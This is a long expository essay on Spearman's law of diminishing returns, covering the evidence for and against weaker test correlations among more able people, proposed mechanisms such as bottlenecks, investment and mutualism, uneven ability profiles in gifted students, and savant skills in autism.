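Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis*, combined 408 studies from 106 articles published over a hundred years. The average correlation between tests was lower in populations of higher ability, and so were the tests' loadings on g. Both measures also rose with age, which makes age a serious confounder when comparing people who differ in both age and ability. The effects were nearly constant across the century.

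This is the strongest evidence that the direction of the effect isn't peculiar to one test battery or research team. The effect has also been constant over time, although tests, schooling and statistical methods changed greatly between Spearman's day and 2017. An artefact of one generation of tests should have disappeared as the tests changed. An artefact shared by all generations would have remained, however, and combining hundreds of studies makes the estimate more precise without removing a bias they have in common.

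Pooling also mixes correlations from batteries that aren't comparable. Over 408 studies this should mostly average out, unless researchers who study less able people tend to choose narrower batteries. Positive results may also be more likely to be published. Among the failures to find the law, Facon lists Pagliari's unpublished 1998 doctoral thesis from Edinburgh. A search confined to published articles would miss such work.

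*Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022) takes the opposite approach and reviews only studies that met its standards for sound methods. It covers 33 reports containing 51 studies, with 264,300 participants in total. The results mostly supported ability differentiation in both children and adults. They did not support the older idea that abilities separate as children grow up, so age is unlikely to explain the effect of ability. The review recommends that future work pool the original data of individual participants so that researchers can analyse every sample in the same way.

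The review describes the effects of ability as large enough to matter in practice. Whether they do depends on what someone wants to use the tests for. Suppose that a psychologist adds up the scores on ten tests that all correlate equally, at r. The fraction of the variance in the total that g accounts for is then

10r / (1 + 9r)

With Detterman and Daniel's correlations for adults, this comes to 93% in the lowest group, 85% in the next and 78% in the highest. A total score is therefore a somewhat poorer measure of g among more able adults, but still a good one. The share of a single test's variance that g accounts for falls much more, from 56% in the lowest group to 26% in the highest. Judging an able person's general ability from one test, such as vocabulary, will therefore often lead to large errors. If the general factor's share changes by only two points, as in the Irish sample, the change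 has no noticeable effect on either use of the tests.

*Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns and national ability* (2013) analyses countries instead of people, using each country's average results in international school tests as its scores. The loadings were lower among the higher-scoring countries, even after corrections for age and school attendance. The paper infers that tests may predict real outcomes less well in those countries. But correlations between national averages depend on things such as how countries run their schools, so they can weaken without any change in how abilities correlate among pupils within a country.

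### Studies that found nothing or the reverse

Facon found almost no evidence of the law in the standardisation sample of a French test for children aged 4 to 9. He split 574 children at the average score on one of the seven subtests, compared the correlations among the other six between the two groups, and repeated this for each subtest. The difference ranged from 0.076 in favour of the law, when he split the children by vocabulary, to 0.028 against it, when he split them by ability to complete series. Averaged over the seven comparisons, the correlation was 0.36 among the less able children and 0.35 among the more able.

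This is a fairly careful null result. The tests were about equally reliable in both groups, and the less able children's scores varied slightly more, which should have made the pattern the law predicts easier to find. But Facon split the children at the middle, so the contrast in ability was moderate, and a few hundred children can't rule out a small effect. His average difference is about as large as the one te Nijenhuis and Hartmann counted as support for the law, although the two may not be in the same units.

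Facon suspected that the children were too young. In Jensen's data the gap between the lower and upper halves grew from 0.06 at ages 6 to 11 to 0.25 at ages 25 to 54, almost entirely because correlations rose in the lower half. However, the older groups took a different test, so some of the growth may come from the change of test. In 2006 Facon found that the gap also widened with age among French children aged 7 to 15, and in 2007 Arden and Plomin suggested that the effect might emerge only later in development.

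Tucker-Drob's results don't fit this explanation well. Among his schoolchildren, some as young as four, age significantly affected the bending for only two of the seven abilities, and the two effects were in opposite directions. The 2022 review found only a few studies in which ability differentiation grew stronger with age. Age may explain Facon's null result, but nobody has established that it does.

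Some studies of adults also found no effect, so the youth of the participants can't explain those results. Nesselroade and Thompson (1995) compared abler and less able twins aged 49 to 92. They first analysed one twin from each pair, then used the other twins to check the result. According to Tucker-Drob, the number of factors and the size of the loadings were the same in both ability groups. The effect was also absent from later Wechsler standardisation samples of children and adults in the United States, Canada and Australia, and from a Dutch sample of adults. The German samples for the same family of tests do show it, so either the effect differs between populations or the result depends on the method of analysis.

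Fogarty and Stankov made the strongest claim, that harder tests would reverse the law. They report that the paired tasks correlated significantly more among the high-scoring boys than among the low-scoring ones, with a test statistic of 1.70, above the 1.64 needed for significance. The usual formula for comparing two correlations gives about 1.5 with their figures, just below that threshold. A second test, which compared all the correlations in the two groups at once, also found no significant difference.

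Their results also raise a question about the role of difficulty. The boys did each task on its own as well as paired with another, and the reversal already appeared in the single tasks. There, the first principal component accounted for 58% of the variance among the high scorers and 39% among the low scorers, compared with 67% and 37% in the paired tasks. With three measures in each analysis, the first component would account for a third of the variance even if nothing correlated, so the low scorers showed almost no general factor in either condition. Making the tasks harder may have strengthened the general factor a little among the high scorers, but groups of 25 and 20 are too small to tell.

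The second study, which used speed tests, is better evidence against a universal law. Fogarty and Stankov tested 179 people, most of them psychology students, and compared the 28 with the highest general ability to the 29 with the lowest. The first component accounted for 60% of the variance in the high group and 58% in the low group. But the low group had IQs of roughly 92 to 103, so the study compared average people with very able ones. Detterman and Daniel's table shows only a modest decline over that range, and a study with groups this small would probably not have detected it.

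Fogarty and Stankov concluded that the law seems to depend on the very high correlations at the extreme lower end of ability. This is a fair reading of the 1989 data, but it fits less well with Tucker-Drob's analysis of people near the average, unless some property of the scores produced the curvature in that analysis.

### Can skewed tests produce the law?

Murray and colleagues found that skewed test scores can do this when researchers compare groups. Scores are positively skewed if most people score fairly low and a few score much higher, and negatively skewed if most people score fairly high and a few score much lower. In their simulated data, positive skew produced the law and negative skew produced its reverse, even in amounts that researchers usually consider harmless. The researchers then broadly reproduced these effects with real scores from the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart.

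They conclude that comparisons between groups can't distinguish a true change in the structure of ability from a quirk of the tests. This affects most of the literature and weakens Blum and Holling's meta-analysis as support for the law. It could also explain why the results of group comparisons vary so much, since two test batteries with different skews could produce opposite results for the same people.

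But this argument conflicts with the one about ceilings. A test that is too easy for able people bunches them near the top and leaves a tail of low scorers, which is negative skew. Fogarty and Stankov think that such tests produce the law's pattern, whereas in Murray and colleagues' simulations negative skew produced the reverse. A sceptic therefore has to look at a battery's actual scores before choosing between the two explanations. Publishers also routinely reshape scores into a bell curve, which removes most of the skew, so Murray and colleagues' artefact should be weak in studies that used such scores.

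Murray and colleagues found a more important limit to this artefact when they applied newer methods to the same simulated data. They tested for loadings that change with g and for a skewed g, and found neither. The skewed tests instead produced specific variance that changed with ability. So the artefact can't easily explain the changing loadings in Tucker-Drob's data. But it is a serious problem for the claim that abler people have more uneven abilities, because that claim rests on larger specific variance, which skewed tests can produce on their own.

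The newer methods have their own weakness. They gave misleading results in the simulations by Korneev and colleagues when the scales were badly spaced. Korneev and colleagues point out that research on how genes and environments interact faces a similar problem. In that field, Murray and others showed in 2016 that a badly scaled measurement can bias the result and sometimes reverse its direction. The best defence is to use scores based on the difficulty of the questions. In both studies that used such scores, Tucker-Drob's and the one of military recruits, the loadings fell as ability rose.

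### What survives

The evidence for the law is strongest among people of low ability. Correlations between tests are higher in Detterman and Daniel's lowest groups than in the rest, by more than a modest difference in range could explain, and Facon's work on intellectual disability points the same way. Illness or language difficulties that lower all of a person's scores could still contribute to the high correlations, since a group of very low scorers will contain more people with such problems. That would change the explanation for the correlations, but psychologists who test people of low ability would still find them.

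The evidence suggests that the general factor weakens from average ability upwards, but doesn't establish by how much. The nonlinear analyses mostly show this weakening, including those that used scores based on question difficulty, and Murray and colleagues' argument hardly affects them. However, one adolescent sample showed little sign of the effect, large standardisation samples produced several null results, and group comparisons showed a difference of about two points. Because the effect can vanish when researchers change the sample or the battery, it is probably small in much of the population. It may also be confined to some abilities, as the contrast between knowledge and spatial thinking among Tucker-Drob's schoolchildren suggests.

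No one has shown that the general factor disappears among able people. Even in Detterman and Daniel's highest groups, where measurement error and a restricted range both lower the correlations, the tests correlate at 0.22 and 0.26 on average. Someone in the top group who does well on one test is still more likely than others in that group to do well on another.

There is much more evidence that the general factor is weaker among abler people than that they have wider gaps between each person's own abilities. Tucker-Drob's model couldn't have detected wider gaps, and the results from the military recruits mostly point the other way.

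## Why abler people might differ more from skill to skill

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms that would weaken the general factor among abler people, but only some of these would also widen the gaps between an abler person's own skills. None has won general acceptance. *Intelligence and the Differentiation Hypothesis* (Deary, Egan and colleagues, 1996), the study of the Irish schoolchildren, called the explanations of the time "largely metaphorical". *Commentary on Kovacs and Conway Process Overlap Theory* (2016) said the cause had still not been satisfactorily explained.

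### Mental energy and weak central processes

Spearman's explanation was that extra mental energy adds less and less to performance. This corresponds to the flatter loadings in the two-test model, which left the typical gap between a person's scores unchanged. His explanation therefore predicts that scores are less correlated among abler people, but not that abler people's skills are more uneven.

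Douglas Detterman pictured intelligence as a system of independent parts rather than a common energy, with many of the parts depending on a few central ones. If a central part works badly, it limits everything that depends on it, and the person's abilities all end up at a similar low level. Among people with such a deficit, scores correlate because the limit is lower for some than for others. People without one have no common limit, so their abilities can vary freely. According to Fogarty and Stankov, Detterman argued that Spearman's interpretation of the law makes g a measure of stupidity, not intelligence.

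Mike Anderson proposed a similar theory in 1992. In it, one basic processor limits several specialised ones, and the slower it is, the more it limits them. Deary and colleagues find this hard to distinguish from Spearman's account. One difference is that in Spearman's account more energy always helps a little, whereas in Anderson's raising the limit stops helping once it is above what the task needs.

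Detterman (1989), in *Models of mental functioning*, reports some evidence that the parts are independent. He gave 141 high-school students a set of simple computerised tasks, such as reacting to a light or remembering where a shape had appeared. Single measures from these tasks correlated with IQ at only 0.29 on average, but combined measures correlated with it at 0.75 to 0.85. Eight uncorrelated measures, each correlating with IQ at 0.29, would together reach 0.82, so the result is what independent parts would produce. But it doesn't show that a weak central part holds the others down, and Detterman's later experiments suggested that even these simple tasks were far more complex than he had thought.

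### A bottleneck in numbers

Suppose a person's score on a test is the lower of two quantities, a capacity that every test needs and a skill that only this test needs. Someone with a verbal skill of 8, a spatial skill of 4 and a capacity of 3 will score 3 on both the verbal and the spatial test. With a capacity of 5, the scores are 5 and 4. With 7, they are 7 and 4, and with 9 they are 8 and 4. The gap between the scores grows from 0 to 4 even though the two skills stay the same.

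To get correlations we need groups of people. Let a person's verbal and spatial skills each be 4, 6 or 8 with equal probability, independently of each other and of capacity. In the least able group, half the people have a capacity of 3 and half have 5. Those with 3 always score 3. Those with 5 score 4, 5 or 5 when their skill is 4, 6 or 8, for an average of 4.67. The two tests vary together only because these averages differ, so their covariance is the square of half the difference, or 0.694. Differences in skill add 0.111 to each test's variance, for a total of 0.806. The correlation is 0.694/0.806, or 0.86. The same steps give the other rows of this table.

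| Capacities in the group | Average score | Correlation between the tests | Typical gap between a person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 3.8 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 5 and 7 | 5.2 | 0.22 | 1.33 |
| 7 and 9 | 5.8 | 0.01 | 2.05 |

The correlation falls because most people in the top group have more capacity than their skills can use, so differences in capacity hardly affect their scores. Range restriction doesn't explain the fall, since capacity varies equally in all three groups.

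Most of the fall in correlation happens between the first two groups, much as in Detterman and Daniel's data. But the correlation almost disappears in the top group, whereas real tests still correlate among the most able people. Either a bottleneck still limits some able people, or the general factor has other sources too.

Unlike Spearman's energy explanation, the bottleneck explanation also predicts that an abler person's scores will differ more from skill to skill. The gaps between the underlying skills are the same size in every group, with a standard deviation of 2.31, but a bottleneck hides this unevenness in less able people's scores.

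### Executive processes as the bottleneck

*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) identifies the shared capacity with executive processes, which keep a goal in mind, hold information during other work and suppress tempting wrong answers. Its example of suppression is the series 2, 4, 8, where the obvious next number, 16, is not among the answer choices. A person has to abandon doubling and look for another rule, such as adding 2, then 4, then 6, which gives 14. A shape puzzle can require the same kind of suppression, so scores on the two tests will correlate even though only one uses numbers.

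In this theory there is no single general ability in anyone's head. There are several executive processes, different tests draw on overlapping selections of them, and the general factor summarizes the overlap. The theory replaces the sharp limit of our example with a multiplication:

chance of solving a question = chance of meeting its executive demands × chance of meeting its specific demands

Each chance on the right has the form 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the sum of a × (θ − b) over the processes of that kind. θ is the person's strength in a process, b is the difficulty of the demand, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger people from weaker ones. A strong verbal process can make up for a weak one because strengths are added within each kind, but it can't make up for an executive failure because the chances are multiplied.

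For example, suppose one person has a 50% chance of meeting a question's specific demands and another has a 90% chance. If both have a 30% chance of meeting its executive demands, they solve it 15% and 27% of the time, a difference of 12 percentage points. If both have a 90% chance of meeting the executive demands, they solve it 45% and 81% of the time, a difference of 36 points. The same difference in specific skill therefore produces a gap in success rates three times as large when executive failures are rare.

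Kovacs and Conway compare this to colour vision. A puzzle with coloured shapes requires it, but differences in colour vision won't affect scores in a group where everyone sees colours well. In a group with impaired colour vision, those differences could explain much of the variation in scores.

John Duncan and colleagues found some evidence that executive processes can limit people in this way. They showed people two streams of letters and digits side by side and told them to read out only the letters on one side. Near the end of each trial, a plus or minus sign indicated which side to watch from then on. Some people ignored the sign, although they could recall the instructions both before and after the task. Nearly everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average on a reasoning test did this, and hardly anyone who scored above average did. When the experimenters drew attention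 to each error, the same people performed normally. Abler people seem to have passed this limit, but the experiments don't show that it causes the correlations between intelligence tests.

People's slowest reaction times also predict g better than their fastest ones do, which makes sense if lapses of attention hold people back. Thomas Coyle did not find this pattern among people in the top 1% of ability. That fits the theory too, although such people differ so little in g that any correlation with g would be hard to detect.

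Another difficulty is that working-memory tests, which are meant to measure executive processes, correlated with g at only 0.48 in one meta-analysis, so they account for about 23% of the variance in g. Kovacs and Conway accept that the general factor may have other sources.

### Investment in chosen fields

Christopher Brand, one of Deary's co-authors, compared intelligence to income. People with little money spend most of it on housing, food, clothing and children, while richer people can spend theirs on almost anything. Abler people may likewise have ability left over after meeting ordinary demands, and may put it into mathematics, languages or chess, depending on their interests. This would create differences between a person's skills, whereas removing a bottleneck would only reveal existing ones.

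Investment takes time, so its effects should grow over the years and be largest in tests of learned knowledge. There is some support for the second prediction. Deary and colleagues note that large studies that found differentiation tended to use school achievement tests or measures of specific knowledge. Tucker-Drob also found that, among abler schoolchildren, the influence of g fell much more for knowledge than for spatial thinking. But Detterman and Daniel's data count against spare ability as the main cause, because correlations stop falling at an IQ of about 108 instead of continuing to fall towards the top of the range.

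*Developmental Differentiation and Binding of Mental Processes with g through the Life-Span* combines investment with a theory of development. It presents eight studies covering ages 4 to 85 and concludes that a new ability first becomes closely tied to g, and that this tie weakens once the ability is well established. Whether abler people show a weaker general factor would then depend on their age and the ability tested, which could explain some of the conflicting results in children. This dependence also makes the theory harder to refute, unless researchers specify in advance which abilities' ties to g should weaken at which ages.

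### Sampling and mutualism

Two other theories explain the positive manifold without any central process, but neither gives much reason to expect ability differentiation. Godfrey Thomson, whose dispute with Spearman is the subject of *A gaggle of g’s*, began by noting that two sums of dice rolls will correlate if some of the dice count towards both. He suggested that mental tests similarly draw on overlapping samples of many small elements, which he called bonds.

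Suppose two tests each draw on 100 bonds, 50 of which they share, and a person has any given bond with probability p. Each test then has a variance of 100p(1 − p), and their covariance is 50p(1 − p), so the correlation is 0.5 whatever p is. An abler group, whose members have more of the bonds, will show the same correlation as a less able one. This is because bonds add up, so one bond can make up for the lack of another, whereas in the bottleneck example nothing can make up for a lack of capacity.

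In the mutualism model, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities start out unrelated and become correlated during development because progress in one helps the others. Correlations should therefore rise as children grow up. Blum and Holling's meta-analysis found higher correlations at older ages but lower ones at higher ability, and mutualism doesn't obviously explain the second finding. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* adds that schooling and opportunities to learn can strengthen or hinder this mutual support, so the theory is compatible with correlations either rising or falling.

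Kovacs and Conway object that mutualism predicts correlations between very simple mental tasks in adults, and that researchers don't find them. They still consider mutualism a good explanation of how related processes group together. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* suggests that g, sampling and mutualism could all play a role.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

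Most studies of the law measure a pattern that several mechanisms would produce. The size of the gaps between a person's scores would better distinguish these mechanisms. If scores are in constant units, the gaps should stay about the same as ability rises if Spearman was right, and widen if either bottlenecks or investment are responsible. Among the military recruits in Korneev and colleagues' study, specific variance fell on most tests as ability rose, which counts against both bottlenecks and investment. But guessing probably added more random variation to the weaker recruits' scores.

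The Irish data pose a different problem for process overlap theory. When Deary and colleagues divided the pupils by verbal reasoning, the first principal component's share of the variance was about 7 percentage points higher in the less able groups. When they divided the pupils by abstract reasoning, it was 5 to 6 points higher in the more able groups. Kovacs and Conway regard abstract reasoning tests as especially good measures of executive processes, so the bottleneck should have shown most clearly in the second comparison. However, the abstract reasoning scores bunched towards the low end, and only 303 pupils met the criteria for the abler groups.

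Deary and colleagues thought their results favoured a limit built into the mind over investment, to the extent that the general factor's share varied with ability and not with age. This is weak evidence, because their pupils were aged 14 to 17, and three years may be too short for investment to have much effect.

An experiment could lower the shared capacity directly. Lienert and Crott reported in 1964 that correlations between tests are stronger when drugs impair people's performance, as the bottleneck explanation predicts and the investment explanation does not. But the correlations would also rise if the drug lowered all of a person's scores, and did so more for some people than for others, like the illness in Sorjonen and Melin's simulation.

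Making the tasks harder is another way to test the bottleneck explanation. If both tasks in the worked example used up four units of capacity before a person could score anything, the people with capacities of 7 and 9 would have 3 and 5 left, and the correlation between their scores on the two tasks would rise from 0.01 to 0.86. The weakest people would score nothing. A bottleneck can therefore explain both the law and the reversal that Fogarty and Stankov expected when tasks are hard enough.

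Kovacs and Conway also propose a test specific to their theory. If the theory is right, verbal and spatial working-memory tasks should correlate more strongly among below-average people than among above-average people, and this difference should be larger than the difference for tasks that only require remembering a list.

School results provide a less direct test. According to *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?*, if the law extends to school results, g should predict achievement better among less able pupils, and broad abilities such as working memory should predict it better among abler ones. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* reports that, in recent work, the direction and size of these differences may depend on the ability and the school subject. A single bottleneck affecting all subjects in the same way wouldn't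 produce such variation.

### Which explanations require human development

Brand's investment explanation depends on people having interests and years to pursue them. Mutualism and the theory of developmental cycles depend on how abilities influence one another as a person grows up. These explanations apply to other kinds of systems only if those systems learn in a similar way.

The bottleneck theories don't depend on how children develop. Correlations will tend to fall as ability rises in any population where many tasks require the same limited resource, other strengths can't replace it, and weaker members have too little of it while stronger members have more than the tasks require. Spearman's mechanism is just as general because it requires only a shared resource with diminishing returns. Thomson's sampling could also occur in any system built from many small parts, but it would leave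 the correlations unchanged.

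## Uneven profiles in gifted students and savants

If bottlenecks or investment explain why the general factor is weaker among more able people, those people should also have wider gaps between their skills. The usual examples are gifted students who are far better at mathematics than at verbal work, and savants, who combine an outstanding skill with serious disabilities. But wide gaps also occur in populations where Spearman's law is false, so we first need to know how common they are there.

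### How large a gap to expect

Tilt is the difference between one person's scores in two domains, such as mathematics minus verbal. A student who scores 700 in mathematics and 500 in verbal on the SAT, an American university entrance test, has a tilt of 200, and a student with the reverse scores has a tilt of −200. Both have a total of 1,200, which researchers call the student's level.

Suppose we standardise both scores, so that each has a variance of 1, and they correlate at r. The variance of the difference between them is 1 + 1 − 2r, so its standard deviation follows the formula we used earlier for rescaled scores:

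√(2(1 − r))

This is 0.45 when r is 0.9 and 0.85 when r is 0.64. For scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, as on the IQ scale, the formula gives these figures.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of tilt | People with a gap of 15 points or more | People with a gap of 30 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.7 points | 2.5% | 8 in a million |
| 0.64 | 12.7 points | 24% | 1.8% |
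| 0.3 | 17.7 points | 40% | 9% |

A correlation of 0.64 is high for two mental tests, yet nearly a quarter of people would have a gap of 15 points or more between their two scores. Uneven profiles are therefore common even when the general factor is strong.

Some of this unevenness is measurement error. If error makes up 10% of the variance in each test, it adds 0.2 to the variance of tilt. The total variance of tilt is 0.72 when the tests correlate at 0.64, so error accounts for 28% of it. The total falls to 0.2 when the correlation is 0.9, and error then accounts for all of it.

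### Choosing people for one high score

Gifted programmes and talent searches often pick students for a high score in one subject. Most of those students will score lower in any other subject. A very high mathematics score usually reflects high g, high specific ability in mathematics and some luck on the day, but only high g also raises the verbal score. On average, someone who scores x standard deviations above the mean on one test scores r × x standard deviations above it on another, where r is the correlation between the two tests. The next table shows the effect of this regression to the mean when the correlation is 0.64 for everyone.

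| Mathematics score | Average verbal score | Average gap | People whose verbal score is at least 15 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| 115 | 110 | 5 | 20% |
| 130 | 119 | 11 | 36% |
| 145 | 129 | 16 | 54% |

Spearman's law is false in this population, because the loadings and the specific variance are the same at every level of ability. Even so, the students with the best mathematics scores have much larger gaps in favour of mathematics than average students. At the low end of the scale, the gap favours verbal ability, and people with a mathematics score of 70 have an average verbal score of 81.

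We can avoid the problem by sorting people by the sum of the two scores. The standard deviation of tilt in this population is then 12.7 points at every total. If tilt varied more among real students with high totals than among those with average totals, that would be evidence that unevenness grows with ability, provided both tests measure equally well at both levels.

Sorting people by total score still distorts correlations, as it does in studies of Spearman's law. Among the top 1% by total score, mathematics and verbal scores would correlate at −0.39, and tilt would account for 69% of the variance in the two scores, compared with 18% in the whole population. A researcher who studied only this group might conclude that general ability hardly matters among the gifted and specific strengths matter a great deal, even though their profiles would be no more uneven than the general population's.

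### Tilt among gifted students

Lubinski and Humphreys (1990) compared mathematically gifted students (497 boys and 508 girls) with the random sample of 95,650 tenth-graders from which they came. The gifted students, about 1% of the sample, were stronger across a wide range of abilities, though their strength was somewhat more specific to mathematics than in the general population.

Selecting students for one ability could produce both findings. The top 1% in mathematics average about 140 on the IQ scale. If another ability correlates with mathematics at 0.64, they will average about 126 on it, far above the population average but 14 points below their mathematics average. The result is therefore weak evidence that their abilities are unusually specialised, but good evidence that a general factor is present among students at this level, because without one they would have been average at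 everything except mathematics.

In *Multipotentiality Among the Intellectually Gifted* (1996), Achter, Lubinski and Benbow rejected the idea, often assumed by counsellors, that gifted students are about equally good at everything and could succeed in almost any career. Psychologists call this multipotentiality, and Lubinski and Benbow (2021) still find no evidence for it. A ceiling effect can easily create the impression of multipotentiality, because a child who gets nearly full marks in both mathematics and reading will seem equally good at both.

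Lohman, Gambrell and Lakin (2008) addressed uneven profiles in *The Commonality of Extreme Discrepancies in the Ability Profiles of Academically Gifted Students*. As the title indicates, such discrepancies are common in this group. But the figures above imply that they should be common in any group, and even more common among students who qualified as gifted on their best score. To support Spearman's law, extreme discrepancies would have to be more common among students with high average scores than among those with ordinary averages, on tests with enough hard questions for both groups.

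*Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2007) provides the best evidence that tilt matters. The study followed 2,409 people who had taken the SAT by the age of 13 and were in the top 1% of ability. Because the SAT is meant for students about to enter university, few children of that age come close to full marks, so it can reveal differences that an ordinary school test would hide. More than 25 years later, the study compared their literary, scientific and technical accomplishments with their level and tilt at 13.

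Level helped predict creative accomplishment in general, and tilt was critical for predicting its field, such as whether someone published a novel or secured a patent. Lucky guesses on one part of the test couldn't predict a career decades later, so some of the difference between the two scores at age 13 must have been real and lasting.

The study doesn't show that tilt is larger or more important among the gifted than among other people, because everyone in it was in the top 1%. The narrow range of totals also makes tilt look more important compared with level. Level still made a difference. Lubinski and Benbow report that people in the top quarter of the top 1% were much more likely than those in the bottom quarter to hold a patent or to have an income in the top 5% by their mid-thirties. Similar differences appeared after researchers took education and the quality of the university into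 account. Extra ability evidently remains useful far into the range where Spearman expected diminishing returns, although this doesn't tell us how strongly mental tests correlate there.

Thomas Coyle's 2022 paper *Sex differences in spatial and mechanical tilt* presents its results as support for investment theories. Another of his papers from that year reports that processing speed mediates the development of tilt in adolescence, meaning that faster mental processing accounts for part of the statistical link between age and tilt. This fits investment theories, because a teenager who thinks faster can learn more in a favourite subject. It fits Anderson's bottleneck equally well, because faster processing would loosen the bottleneck. Both explanations are about development, and they could hold even if abler and less able people of the same age did not differ in tilt.

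### How many savants there are

*The savant syndrome* (Treffert, 2009) describes a rare condition in which people with serious mental disabilities, often autism, have an "island of genius" that contrasts with their overall handicap. According to Treffert, as many as one in ten autistic people have such abilities to some degree, and the syndrome also occurs with other developmental disabilities and with brain injury or disease.

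The figure of one in ten matches the most quoted estimate, which comes from a postal survey of parents that Bernard Rimland published in 1978. Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014), in *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism*, list it alongside later surveys by Bölte and Poustka, Bennett and Heaton, Rapin, and themselves. Howlin, Goode and colleagues (2009), in *Savant skills in autism*, and Daniel and Menashe (2020), in *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences*, each give another estimate. All seven estimates relied on parents' reports.

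| Researchers | Autistic people in the study | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rimland | children | any "special abilities" | 10% |
| Bölte and Poustka | 254, ages 6–49 | a current skill above the person's own general level and above that expected for their age | 13% |
| Howlin and colleagues | 93, ages 21–55 | an outstanding skill, above the person's own level and that of other people their age | 26% |
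| Daniel and Menashe | 2,744 children | at least one savant skill | 26% |
| Bennett and Heaton | 125, ages 3–20 | a skill outstanding for that person's level of functioning | 42% |
| Meilleur and colleagues | 254, ages 2–39 | as for Bölte and Poustka, but current or past | 63% |
| Rapin | 51 "high-functioning" children | unusually well developed memory | 71% |

Some of this variation comes from different definitions, since a memory that impresses a parent is much more common than a skill that would be remarkable in anyone. Treffert (2014) defines prodigious savants as those whose skill would make a person without a disability a prodigy or genius. None of the surveys in the table applied a standard this strict, so none measured how common prodigious savants are.

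Definitions don't fully explain why the estimates differ. Bölte and Poustka used versions of the same interview questions as Meilleur and colleagues, but found savant skills in only 13% of people, compared with 63%. Meilleur and colleagues suggest that their figure is higher partly because they also counted skills people had since lost. But this can explain little of the difference, because only about 5% had lost all their skills, and well over half of the participants would still have counted without them. Their participants also had higher IQs, averaging 87 compared with 73 in the earlier study, which may explain more of the difference. Parents may also have answered differently in the two settings. Because similar questions produced such different estimates, we can't determine the true rate from them.

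These surveys also did not put the same questions to parents of children without autism, which is a weakness because many ordinary people have one ability well above another, as the first table in this section shows. Meilleur and colleagues provided a comparison by testing some of their participants in the laboratory on detecting small differences in pitch and copying patterns with coloured blocks. Of 40 autistic people, 57.5% scored at least one standard deviation above their own IQ on at least one of the two tasks, compared with 13% of 38 people without autism. The groups were small, and autistic people were already known to do well on these tasks, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

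### Savants' general ability

Savants' IQs depend considerably on the test. The autistic people in Meilleur and colleagues' survey averaged 87 on the Wechsler tests, many of which require language, but the equivalent of 108 on Raven's matrices, a nonverbal test in which people complete patterns. Not everyone took both tests, but the results still suggest that some autistic people with limited speech reason much better than their Wechsler scores imply. The gap between a savant's special skill and low general score may therefore be partly due to a test that relies heavily on the person's weakest area.

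Autistic people with savant skills had higher average intelligence test scores than those without. In Meilleur and colleagues' survey, people with at least one skill averaged about 90 on the Wechsler tests and 110 on Raven's matrices, while people without any averaged 80 and 101. Daniel and Menashe also found higher IQs in the savant group. In Howlin and colleagues' study, nobody with a reported talent had a nonverbal IQ below 50.

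Meilleur and colleagues' survey counted a skill only if it was above both the level expected for the person's age and the person's own general level. People with higher general ability meet the first condition more easily, so the survey result does not show that unevenness grows with ability. The laboratory tasks used only the second condition, and there the relationship reversed. Autistic people with a peak on those tasks had an average Wechsler IQ of 89, compared with 104 for those without one.

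The reversal doesn't prove that less able people have more uneven profiles, either. The researchers measured a peak by subtracting a person's IQ from their score on the task, and regression to the mean makes that difference larger for people with low IQs. If the task correlates with IQ at 0.3, people with an IQ of 85 will average 95.5 on it, 10.5 points above their IQ, while people with an IQ of 115 will average 104.5, 10.5 points below theirs. The relationship between savant skills and general ability can therefore be positive or negative depending on how researchers define a skill.

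### What savants can do

Special memory was the most common skill in Meilleur and colleagues' survey, at 52.5%. Visual and spatial skills followed at 32%, reading at 22%, and drawing, music and calculation at about 17% each. Calendar calculation, which means naming the day of the week for any date, is perhaps the best-known savant skill, but it is less common. In *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, participants reported 26 cases of exceptional memory, 16 each of art and mathematics, 12 of absolute pitch and only three of calendar calculation.

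These skills are often less isolated than the word "island" implies. In Meilleur and colleagues' survey, 72% of people with at least one skill had more than one. If the six kinds of skill occurred independently at the rates above, about 86% of the sample would have had at least one, and 59% of those people would have had more than one. Only 63% had any, so the skills were concentrated in fewer people than expected by chance. Talents within this autistic group therefore seem to be positively related, as ordinary test scores are. Age may be part of the reason, because older participants had more reported skills. Some parents may also have been more generous in their reports.

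Howlin and colleagues found less overlap between talents that parents reported and strengths on intelligence tests. About a quarter of the people they assessed had a talent and about a quarter had a strength, but fewer than one in ten had both. Meilleur and colleagues likewise concluded that people with a strength in a laboratory task of hearing or vision weren't more likely to have a talent in the same sense, but their data are less clear. People with musical talent had much higher odds of a strength in detecting pitch, but the study had so few participants that this result fell just short of statistical significance.

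Treffert's *The savant syndrome* describes every savant skill as linked to massive memory. In Meilleur and colleagues' survey, parents reported a special memory in about 80% of the people with a talent. That doesn't support "every" unless parents overlooked memory when it served another skill.

Beate Hermelin and Neil O'Connor emphasised rules instead. They studied calendar calculators and argued that these people make use of regularities in the calendar, so their skill is more than a store of memorised dates. The regularities are quite simple. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, so a given date moves forward one weekday each year, or two when a leap day comes in between. The 31st of July was a Friday in 1914, a Saturday in 1915 and a Monday in 1916. Over 28 years the date moves forward 35 weekdays, exactly five weeks, so it was a Friday again in 1942. (Some century years break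 the cycle because they have no leap day.)

*In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language* describes how some autistic people learn the calendar's rules from a limited number of calendars, without being taught or consciously following a procedure. They can also list the years in which March begins on a Friday as quickly as they can name the weekday for a date, which is hard to explain by rote memory alone. The calendar is a small, closed system with the same few rules throughout, so someone can master it while finding less regular subjects very difficult.

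Pring retells the well-documented case of Nadia, a child whom the psychologist Lorna Selfe studied. Nadia had no language skills and poor comprehension, but at three and a half she developed an exceptional ability to draw. Doctors diagnosed her with autism when she was six. Savant artists commonly draw in linear perspective, which means ignoring the normal tendency to see an object as the same size whether it is near or far.

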